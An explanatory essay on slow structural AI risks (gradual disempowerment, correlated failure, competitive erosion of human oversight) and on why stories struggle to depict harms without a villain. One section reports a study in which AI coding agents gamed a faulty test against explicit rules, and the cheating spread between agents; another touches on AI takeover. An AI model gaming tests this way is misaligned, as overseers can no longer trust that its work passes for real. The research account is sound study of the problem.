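# Why Slow, Structural AI Risks Are Hard to Turn into Stories

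## Three AI risks that have no single culprit

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) asks how AI systems could harm people, from one wrong diagnosis to the end of human control over civilisation. Much of it deals with accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not want, and with misuse, in which a person uses a system for a bad purpose. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the governance scholars Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the category of structural risks to complement these two. Structural risks arise from the situation that the technology creates, and there may be no faulty part or guilty person behind them.

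A diffuse structural risk is a danger that arises from interactions among many actors and systems, without anyone intending the harm. Three matter most here. In gradual disempowerment, people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. In a correlated failure, many systems break at once because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. In the competitive erosion of oversight, human checks on AI weaken because those who keep them fall behind their rivals.

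Each of these structural risks can do serious damage while nearly everyone involved behaves sensibly, so none has a villain, meaning a character (human or machine) whose intentions cause the harm. The AI dangers most people know from films do have villains. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew, and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war to get rid of humanity.

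### Gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case. It starts from the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do, which people seldom ask because the answer seems obvious.

These institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the institutions' dependence on people. Institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep them alive, fairly capable and reasonably willing. The researchers suggest that hardly anyone notices this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

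The first risk is economic. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, even if none of them care about the customer, and because the customer has money from a job of their own. If AI does the work instead, the wages stop, and so does the spending through which people influence what firms make.

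Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A country that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey, and must worry that they will refuse an order or that crowds will rise up. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would have much less to fear from either. Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in rentier states, which draw their income from oil or similar rents, tax their citizens little and are less accountable to them. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

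Ideas, songs and ideologies have always needed people to hold and spread them. This roughly limited the damage they could do, because a creed that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of the culture that circulates, a harmful creed could outlast the people it harms.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

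People would let it happen mostly because each step is reasonable. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that delegates more to AI, and a government that keeps its human administrators and planners worries about a neighbour that replaces them with AI. The early stages may also be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer in absolute terms but make a shrinking share of decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because machines put those resources to more profitable use. Growth and crime figures could look excellent throughout the relative stage.

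The obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxes AI profits heavily and pays every citizen an income, it solves the wage problem but weakens citizens politically, because they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires a deliberate scheme by AI systems or anyone else. The drift would continue even if every system carried out its instructions faithfully.

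The argument is weakest at its last step, from lost influence to lost welfare. Wiblin pressed Duvenaud on this, suggesting that if people own the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. But he conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent forever. He claims that they would be in a very vulnerable position, which is easier to defend. The whole case remains a chain of plausible incentives that nobody has observed from end to end, and Kulveit and colleagues call for new statistics, such as the AI share of national output, to detect whether the process has begun.

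### Correlated failure

Gradual disempowerment would take years or decades. A correlated failure can happen in one morning, after a long and uneventful build-up.

Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on a different AI tool to sort incoming patients, and each tool fails one day in 100, independently of the others. On average, one tool is down each day, and on more than a third of days none is. Ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. When one hospital's tool fails, the hospital across town almost certainly has a working one and can take the ambulances.

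If all 100 hospitals instead use the same tool, with the same failure rate, each still averages one failure per 100 days, and anyone who checks a single hospital's record will find no change. But three or four times a year the tool fails at all 100 on the same day, so none can turn to a nearby hospital for help.

The difference lies in the spread around the average. With *n* hospitals, a failure chance of *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between any two hospitals' failures, the variance of the daily number of failures is

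*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*].

When the tools are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the typical deviation from the average is about one hospital. When all share one tool, *ρ* is 1 and the typical deviation is about ten. A modest *ρ* of 0.1 makes the deviation more than three times as large as it is with independent tools.

No manager in this example has done anything foolish. Suppose the shared tool is better and fails only one day in 200. Each hospital that switches halves its own failures, so each is right to switch, but once all have switched, every hospital in the country fails on the same day about twice a year. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized this problem in 2021 for shared scoring rules, the kind that rank job applicants. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a rule that looks best to each decision-maker can leave society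 worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, because the errors coincide.

Something close to the hospital example has already happened, though with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, which crashed. There was no attacker. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from the outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly involved patients, including fetal monitors and access to medical images. Most services came back within six hours. The scans cannot show how well staff coped in the meantime, so the study is a better measure of how widespread the failure was than of how much harm it did.

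Buying from different suppliers may not be a sufficient defence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of language models, the systems behind chatbots, answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

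The same researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, fewer than one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of different ones, about one in five got none. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation may come from questions whose answers were already in the training data. All these models are now old, but if more accurate models make more similar errors, newer ones are unlikely to fix the problem, and 100 hospitals using 100 brands of tool may have far fewer than 100 independent tools.

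### Competitive erosion of oversight

Human review could catch some of these failures before they spread. It is also slow and expensive, and that exposes it to competition.

Suppose two firms sell the same AI service in a market worth 10 million a year. Each can pay 1 million to have people review what its system does, or drop the review and move faster. If both make the same choice, they each get 5 million of the market. If only one drops review, it gets 8 million and its rival gets 2 million. Each firm that drops review also makes an accident more likely, and the resulting loss of trust in the industry costs each of them 2 million. The figures are made up, but they produce a well-known pattern, the prisoner's dilemma.

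| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A cuts review** | A gets 6, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 6 by cutting and 4 by keeping. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and loses 1 by keeping. So A cuts its reviewers no matter what B does. B reasons the same way, and both finish with 1 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm wants an accident. But a manager who keeps the reviewers out of conscience shrinks the firm without preventing an accident at the rival. The table leaves out the people outside the two firms whom an accident would hurt.

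The dilemma depends on the numbers. Cutting review gains a firm 4 (3 in extra sales and 1 in saved wages) and costs it 2 in accidents. If courts or regulators raised that accident cost to 5, keeping review would be more profitable and the dilemma would disappear. Real firms also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them chances to cooperate that the table leaves out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired volunteers repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned them more money. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum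 would make people more careful and that risk-lovers would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing maximums of 60% and 90% behaved alike, and players' measured taste for risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round and, to a lesser degree, if they were behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The volunteers also weren't running AI companies, and they bore the risk of their choices themselves. Still, the result fits the table fairly well, because the pressure came more from the other player's move than from anyone's appetite for risk.

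People inside the industry describe a similar pressure. On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because, they said, "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter with comments from signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.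 Axios compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter is testimony from a minority of staff. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduced, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter is also about the speed of development, with stronger oversight as one benefit of extra time, so it relates only indirectly to the two firms and their reviewers. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, made the connection directly, writing that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk."

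### Cheating without a ringleader

Tables and letters do not show whether harm can spread through a group with nobody directing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured a case of this among AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents in total, and wrote down the design and predictions of each one before running it.

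Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, with the file still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up traced the rise to one sentence that only the teams had been given, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of 68 lone agents who read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it. After the first round, cheating spread through the shared file.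 Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held that share to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

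The most telling result about culprits comes from a test in which Vaid had the cheating agent recommend its method to the others in a team chat. The recommendation made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 cheating when it was given and 54 of 84 when it was not. The agents followed what the record showed to be normal rather than following a leader. This is an emergent process, meaning a pattern that many interacting parts produce without any of them planning it.

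The study has clear limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, though not in the teams of 4 and 16, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. So the spread of cheating depends on the model and the set-up. The agents that cheated also bear some blame, since each broke an explicit rule, though none intended the cheating to spread.

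### How takeover differs

In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals seize power. Official documents tend to treat this as a form of loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control can happen because people passively cede control or because AI systems actively undermine it. These routes are very different, though they may lead to much the same end state.

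*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. In sudden loss of control, which Chin equates with takeover, the actions of a single capable AI agent lead directly to catastrophe. In gradual loss of control, the harm is unintentional, many agents contribute, and small causes feed back on one another. Chin compares takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, which generals planned in secret. The parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off a cascade among high-speed trading programs. Almost $1 trillion in share value disappeared in under half an hour, though most of it soon returned. Automated trading had spread through the market over the preceding years.

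The Flash Crash shows why the word "slow" can mislead. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, which a very powerful AI causes in a single event, with accumulative ones, in which lesser harms compound over time. In an accumulative catastrophe, fragility builds up slowly, but the collapse can still be abrupt.

Gradual and sudden dangers can also combine. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he thought the most likely future was partial gradual disempowerment, followed by a failure to align AI with human wishes or a much faster takeover. A society that had already handed control of its firms, ministries and armies to AI would be easier to take over.

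### The claim about fiction

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that focusing on catastrophic events and identifiable incidents leads people to underestimate harms that build up through everyday use. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. People underestimate these harms, they say, because there is no striking moment, the causes are hard to identify, and the harms are difficult to measure. This is a position paper about safety debates and assessments. It does not measure public attention or discuss novels and films.

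The claim about fiction goes further. It is that storytellers have little use for a drift story, in which things get worse through many ordinary decisions and without a villain, so they rarely show AI risks that have no culprit. The second part of the claim is that this shortage distorts what the public worries about.

The claim that stories distort public concern about AI implies some standard of balanced concern, and expert ratings are one candidate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths, at 16.6%, against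 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. These are informed opinions and could be wrong. But if the public dreads a machine uprising and gives little thought to the race between companies, its concerns differ from those of the people who study both, and the claim is that stories are part of the reason.

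## What a plot needs and a slow process lacks

Popular films and novels tend to share a basic plot. Somebody wants something and an opponent stands in the way. The main character's choices affect what happens, events reach a turning point, and the ending settles the question the opening raised. Plenty of good stories lack one of these parts, and a few lack most of them, but a writer pitching to a film studio will have to justify leaving them out. It therefore matters which parts the three AI risks can supply.

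All five parts depend on someone acting for reasons. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* (Scherr, 2016) cites the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who wrote that actions have goals, motives and agents whom we can hold responsible for the results, and the narrative theorist David Herman, who describes storytelling as a way of reasoning about why people act as they do. A landslide has causes but no reasons, so it can happen in a story but doesn't work well as the main character. An emergent process is even harder to fit into a story, because the people in it act for reasons but nobody brings about the overall result for a reason.

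### Twelve steps in a benefits office

Suppose a city office decides who gets help with rent. It employs 96 caseworkers at 50,000 a year each, and they decide 48,000 claims a year, or about two per caseworker per working day. Over ten years the office hands this work to AI in twelve steps. At each step, AI takes over the work of eight caseworkers, which saves 400,000 a year.

1. Year 1: software copies paper forms into the database.
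2. Year 1: it checks whether any documents are missing.
3. Year 2: it drafts the letters that caseworkers sign.
4. Year 3: it recommends a decision on every claim.
5. Year 4: it approves the simplest claims by itself.
6. Year 5: caseworkers who reject a recommendation have to write a paragraph explaining why.
7. Year 6: a chatbot takes over the telephone line.
8. Year 7: the software starts refusing simple claims too, and applicants can ask a caseworker to look again.
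9. Year 8: a second AI system handles those requests, and a caseworker signs them off in batches.
10. Year 8: the software decides the complicated claims as well.
11. Year 9: it proposes changes to the rules on evidence, which a manager accepts every three months.
12. Year 10: the last eight caseworkers move to the parks department, and one manager stays to look after the contract.

When people did all the work, they wrongly refused 3% of claims, which is 1,440 a year or about 28 a week. Suppose each step adds 0.2 percentage points, or just under two more wrongful refusals a week. Chance alone already moves the weekly figure by about five, so nobody watching it would notice the effect of any single step. After all twelve steps, the office wrongly refuses 2,592 people a year, 80% more than at the start. In year 1, a refused applicant could also meet someone in person who knew why the claim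 had failed and could change the decision. By year 10 there is no such person, and it is hard to say which step removed them.

Now give this to a screenwriter.

A wrongly refused applicant is the obvious main character, but applicants deal with the office for only a few weeks. One who turns up in year 9 has missed ten of the twelve steps, so the writer has to cover those in a few lines of backstory. A caseworker who stays for the whole decade sees every step, but she has no obvious goal, because for most of that time the software takes away the parts of the job she disliked. To give her a motive, the writer has to invent a premonition in year 3 that nobody in that office had any reason to feel.

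The best candidate for an opponent is the director who approves each step, but the savings keep the city's libraries open, and the director is glad of that. To make the director a villain, the writer has to add a bribe from the contractor or contempt for the poor. Otherwise, the writer has to make the software itself want to drive applicants away.

Each choice is too small for a plot. If the city undid any one of the 12 steps, wrongful refusals would fall by 96 out of 2,592, or less than 4%. So the writer makes the whole outcome depend on one decision, perhaps a council vote on step 12, although 88 of the 96 jobs are gone by then.

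Step 6 is the best candidate for a turning point, because from then on caseworkers have a reason to stop disputing the software's output. But at the time, it was just a new box on a form. A writer would probably invent a more dramatic event, such as a death, a leaked email or a night when the system refuses everybody.

The process also has no ending. A writer needs an event to end on, such as a trial, a resignation or someone switching the system off, but in year 11 the office is running smoothly and the city has started looking at parking permits next.

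Together, these inventions make a story in which a caseworker with a premonition exposes a corrupt director after a tragedy, and a court shuts the system down. It might be a very good film, but the audience would conclude that the city had needed a more honest director, even though such a director would have faced the same budget and signed the same twelve papers.

### Abbott on what stories cannot tell

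The screenwriter may not be entirely to blame. In two essays, from 2003 and 2008, the literary theorist H. Porter Abbott argued that people have this trouble whenever they try to explain emergent processes, in any medium. Raipola's *Unnarratable Matter* lists traffic, the stock market, flocks of birds and the growth of cities among Abbott's examples. In each, a pattern arises from countless local interactions that no leader or plan directs. Abbott even defines emergence as a kind of causation that does not fit readily into a story.

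Abbott's main case is evolution. *Ambulocetus*, the "walking whale", lived about 50 million years ago and could both walk and swim. Anyone can tell the story of a single *Ambulocetus* that was born, went hungry, escaped predators, mated and died. Anyone can also tell the story of the species, which evolved into another species, and then another, until there were dolphins. But no story connects the two, because only the animal wants things and only the species evolves. The words "evolves into" also leave out everything that needs explaining. The change came from millions of small lives adding up, partly by chance, and none of them mattered much.

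The benefits office has the same gap. At one level, a tired caseworker in year 5 accepts a recommendation because rejecting it means writing a paragraph. At the other is the sentence "the city automated its benefits system". That sounds like an explanation because it names an actor and an action, but the city never decided to do it.

According to Abbott, people fill such gaps with a "narrative of centralized control", in which someone or something directs the group. Observers of flocking birds assumed that one bird was leading. Journalists write that the market "responded with panic", as if it were a person. Abbott suspects that these stories appeal because they give people a feeling of mental control, and that people turn to them most readily under stress.

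Scientists, too, sometimes look for a single agent behind a collective process. Scherr describes the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose separate cells gather into a single body when food runs short. Biologists assumed that a special "pacemaker" cell signalled the others to gather, and many stuck to the idea despite good evidence against it. Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the problem in the late 1960s, recalled that the pacemaker idea felt so natural that her original question disappeared.

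Walsh (2011) goes further in *The Force of Fictions*, arguing that an account of change with no agents or purposes feels like no explanation at all, rather than a difficult one. If so, an accurate film about the benefits office might leave its audience waiting for the scene that reveals who was behind it. Walsh admits that this model is inferred from how people behave and talk, without direct evidence about mental processes, so it needs support from the experiments on how readily people see intention.

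The comparison with evolution also has a limit. Natural selection works through millions of animals that are unaware of the process. The benefits office made twelve decisions, all recorded in minutes, and a patient writer could show them in one film. Abbott's argument applies more strongly to gradual disempowerment across a whole economy, where people who never meet make millions of decisions.

### A thriller about losing control

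Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990) is a useful test because Crichton knew about the problem and still wrote a bestseller. In the novel, the company InGen breeds dinosaurs for an island theme park and, as a precaution, makes them all sterile females. Ian Malcolm, a mathematician, warns that a system this complicated will fail in ways nobody can predict. The dinosaurs breed anyway, because InGen's geneticists had filled gaps in the ancient DNA with DNA from other animals, including frogs, and some frogs change sex when all the animals around them are the same sex. Neither the people nor the dinosaurs intended this, and another character works it out only long after it has happened.

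Scherr reads the company's mistake as a case of Abbott's narrative. InGen's scientists think that whoever controls the genes controls the animals, so they overlook what the genes, the animals and the island do together. Crichton titled a series of chapters "Control" and had the park slip a little further out of control as they went on. He hardly narrated the other side of the story, in which nobody is in charge. He conveyed it through graphs of the dinosaur population, Malcolm's lectures on chaos theory and seven stages of a fractal curve (a pattern that repeats at every scale) printed between the chapters.

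In *Jurassic Park*, Crichton has the mathematician Malcolm explain at length that real life does not run in straight lines, but the novel still ends with a punished culprit and a rescue. John Hammond, the head of InGen, falls down a hill and a pack of small dinosaurs eats him, while the likeable characters survive. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who enjoyed the book, complained that if Malcolm's theory were right, nobody in the park should have stood a chance. Steven Spielberg's 1993 film gave Malcolm a smaller part.

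This is good evidence that the pull towards a culprit is strong, since Crichton clearly understood the alternative. It does not show where the pull comes from, because Crichton may have been responding to what thriller readers want rather than to anything in the nature of stories.

### How far narrative can stretch

Herman is more hopeful than Abbott. According to *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative* (McAllister, 2020), Herman accepts that stories work best at human scale but thinks they can still help people understand processes far larger than themselves. The techniques include rearranging time, letting one case stand for many, and showing what might have happened instead. A film about the benefits office could use all three. It could cut from year 3 to year 8, let one city stand for a country, or show the conversation an applicant would have had if the city had stopped at step 4.

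McAllister accepts Abbott's point that emergence may well be impossible to narrate as such. But people tell stories about it all the time, and McAllister prefers to look at what each story manages to do. One example is Christine Brooke-Rose's novel *Subscript* (1999), which covers more than four billion years in nineteen chapters, from early cells to the first villages. A different creature narrates each chapter, and nearly all the evolution happens between chapters. Most of the chapter titles give the time that has passed, such as "Twenty-five million years later". The narrators' grammar evolves too. The cells have no pronouns, a reptile-like animal has "it" and "they", and the apes are the first to say "we".

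The same technique would suit the office. Each of twelve chapters could follow a different caseworker through an ordinary day after one of the steps, with all the change happening between chapters. The early caseworkers would say "I refused it", the later ones would say "we had to refuse it", and by the end someone would read "it was refused" off a screen.

McAllister's other example is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a second plot besides the one about the murderous computer. An ape throws a bone into the air and the film cuts to a spacecraft, skipping the whole of human history in an instant. The film handles huge stretches of time better than most, but it still relies on an outside force to set human development going, a black slab that appears from nowhere and seems to make the apes cleverer. McAllister compares this to stories of intelligent design, but points out that the film makes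 its artificiality obvious.

Newman (2022), in *Limits of Narrative Science*, adds that what nobody can narrate now may become narratable once someone invents a form for it. Newman's example comes from biology, where diagrams of how flowers and pollinators evolve together form a sort of story whose characters are statistical values.

Abbott and McAllister disagree less than it seems, because Abbott is concerned with whether a story gets the causes right and McAllister with whether it is useful. For AI risks, the kind of distortion matters a good deal. A film that shows twelve decisions out of twelve million leaves out nearly everything, but the audience can still learn that nobody planned the result. If the film adds a corrupt director, they will think somebody did. Abbott is probably right that no story can avoid the first kind of distortion. The second kind is avoidable, though an experimental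 novel narrated partly by single cells is weak evidence of what a studio could sell.

### Harm that takes too long

A writer who can do without a villain still has to deal with time. Rob Nixon, a professor of English, uses the term "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as toxic waste seeping into groundwater. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), he asks how writers can make stories out of disasters that are "anonymous and that star nobody". In an interview with the books site Chapter 16, he called time a kind of camouflage. Casualties spread over decades are hard to link to a particular cause, and often nobody counts them.

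Nixon also gives examples of writers and filmmakers who got around the problem. In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling* (2011), Nixon praises Josh Fox's *Gasland*, a documentary about fracking for gas. Groundwater contamination is slow and invisible, so Fox asks householders to hold a cigarette lighter to the kitchen tap, and the water catches fire. Jennifer Redfearn's *Sun Come Up* shows the effects of rising seas in the South Pacific by following one man from the Carteret Islands as he tries to buy land for his people. Wangari Maathai, who founded the Green Belt Movement in Kenya, compared losing topsoil to losing territory to an invading army.

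Each of these techniques supplies a part of a plot that the benefits office example lacks. The burning tap gives the audience a moment when everything changes, the islander is someone who wants something, and Maathai's army is an opponent. None is dishonest, because the water did burn, the islander was looking for land, and nobody mistakes a comparison for an actual army. So a writer can sometimes find the missing part without inventing it. In the benefits office, it might be the waiting room in year 10, with forty chairs and nobody behind the counter.

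AI risks are harder to turn into stories than Nixon's cases in one respect. Poisoned water makes people ill, and a film can show a sick person, but people who lose influence may not visibly lose anything. In the early stage that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they may even be getting richer. Nixon's disasters also tend to have someone responsible who would rather the story not be told. The Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, whom Nixon admires, wrote about oil spills in the Niger delta, and the government executed him for his activism.

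The novelist Amitav Ghosh thinks the difficulty is fairly recent. In *The Great Derangement*, Ghosh (2016) blames a "grid of literary forms and conventions" that developed in the same period as the fossil-fuel economy. Older works such as *The Arabian Nights* moved from one extraordinary event to the next. The modern realist novel pushed such events into the background and brought everyday life forward, using what the critic Franco Moretti calls "fillers", detailed descriptions of ordinary things. In March 1978 Ghosh was caught in the path of the first tornado on record in Delhi, which killed at least 30 people. He tried for years to put a tornado into a novel and failed every time, and he suspected that the scene would look like a desperate contrivance in anyone else's book.

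Nixon worries about events that are too slow, and Ghosh about events that are too sudden and strange. The benefits office is almost all filler, so a realist novelist could describe any day there well. But it lacks the exceptional moments that, as Ghosh points out, even realist novels quietly rely on, such as the chance meeting at the opera in *Madame Bovary*. A correlated failure, such as 100 hospitals losing their systems on the same morning, may instead strike readers as a ridiculous coincidence unless the writer has already explained that the hospitals all use the same tool.

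Ghosh also disputes the idea that a novel has to be about one person. Rediff (2016), an Indian news site, describes his example, the American novelist John Updike's review of a book by Abdelrahman Munif about what oil did to a desert society. Updike complained that the book had no central figure and dealt with "men in the aggregate", when he thought a novel should be an "individual moral adventure". By that standard, the benefits office isn't a proper subject for a novel. The standard also favours some kinds of history over others, making writers more likely to tell stories about the fall of the Berlin Wall or the destruction of the Twin Towers, according to a University of Chicago Press blog post on Ghosh's book.

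### Stories about institutions

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci blames the people who write for film and television. Her 2019 *Scientific American* essay, *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*, distinguishes two ways of telling a story. In psychological storytelling, events come from the personalities and feelings of individuals, and the audience keeps watching because it loves or hates those characters. In sociological storytelling, the characters still have personalities, but the institutions and incentives around them shape what they do. Two signs of sociological storytelling are that viewers can imagine making the same choices as any of the characters, including the bad ones, and that the writers can kill off a leading character and continue the story.

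By this measure, the fantasy series *Game of Thrones* was sociological for most of its run. It killed its apparent hero, Ned Stark, at the end of the first season, and his son two seasons later. More than 17 million people still watched the first episode of its last season. *The Wire*, a drama about Baltimore that moves from the drug trade to the docks, the schools and the newspapers, also had a devoted following. Tufekci describes the star of each season as an institution more than a person. Sociologists writing on The Society Pages took up the argument and called this kind of storytelling an important reason audiences stay loyal.

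In Tufekci's account, *Game of Thrones* went wrong after it outran the novels it came from, when the Hollywood writers in charge fell back on the only method they knew. The clearest case is Daenerys Targaryen, who sets out to free slaves and ends by burning a city. A sociological telling would have shown her gradually becoming a tyrant, shaped by the weapons and power she relied on. The writers kept the ending but replaced the slow change with a single turning point, as the screenwriter had to do with the benefits office. One of them, D. B. Weiss, said in an interview that Daenerys made the decision on the spot, when she saw the castle her family had built.

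Tufekci thinks the habit also does damage outside television. Books and journalism about technology focus on the personalities of people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, although replacing one of them would change little if the incentives stayed the same. Tufekci argues that this is part of the reason societies are struggling to respond to digital technology and machine intelligence.

If Tufekci is right, Abbott's limit matters much less than it seems to, because television has already told stories about structures to huge audiences. But *Game of Thrones* is a weak example for a drift story, because it only shows that audiences will follow a story about institutions when it also has villains and battles. *The Wire* is a better example, since Tufekci finds nobody in it who is simply good or bad, though it still has plenty of murders. The last season of *Game of Thrones* isn't a clean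 test either. As Tufekci admits, it also had plot holes, wild coincidences and characters who seemed to have lost their wits, and viewers may have disliked those instead.

Tufekci points to replacement, a technique that Abbott's argument overlooks. If one character leaves and the next person in the job does the same things, the audience can see that the job leads people to act this way. A writer could give the benefits office three directors, say a penny-pincher, a reformer and a former caseworker, and have each sign four of the twelve papers. The characters would not need to explain the incentives, and viewers could not blame the outcome on a bad director.

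### A limit of the form or a habit of the trade

If the form of stories is the obstacle, authors everywhere should tend to put an agent in control of events, even when they have nothing to sell or know better. If habit is the obstacle, this tendency should vary by period and medium, and weaken when someone with different training takes over. There is some evidence for both. The biologists who believed in the pacemaker cell weren't writing for a studio, so the tendency isn't limited to Hollywood. But *The Wire* avoided such an agent for five seasons, and *Game of Thrones* relied more on one after the source of its plots changed.

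A direct test would be fairly simple, though expensive. Researchers could make two versions of the benefits-office film with the same cast and budget, one with the corrupt director and one with the three ordinary directors, and show each version to people chosen at random. They would then ask viewers who or what was to blame, and whether they would recommend the film to a friend. If viewers of the second version still blamed one of the directors, Abbott would look right. If they understood it and enjoyed it just as much, the film industry's reliance on villains would look like a bad habit. If they understood it but were bored, the studios would have judged their customers correctly.

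The three AI risks do not all stand in the same place.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Correlated failure | Competitive erosion of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone who wants something** | Many people, who mostly get it | Staff trying to keep patients safe | A manager who wants to keep the reviewers |
| **An opponent** | None | None | The rival firm |
| **Choices that matter** | Each is too small | Yes, once the failure has begun | The rival's choices cancel them out |
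| **A turning point** | Visible only in hindsight | The moment everything stops | None before an accident |
| **An end** | None | Service comes back | None |

Of these risks, correlated failure is the easiest to film. It has a climax, it can fit into one day and one building, and disaster films have long worked without villains. The CrowdStrike outage would make a decent one, with nurses working around dead screens until the systems came back. But the film would probably cut the years in which the danger built up, as each hospital sensibly bought the best tool. That would leave a story about one faulty update, and perhaps about the engineer who sent it.

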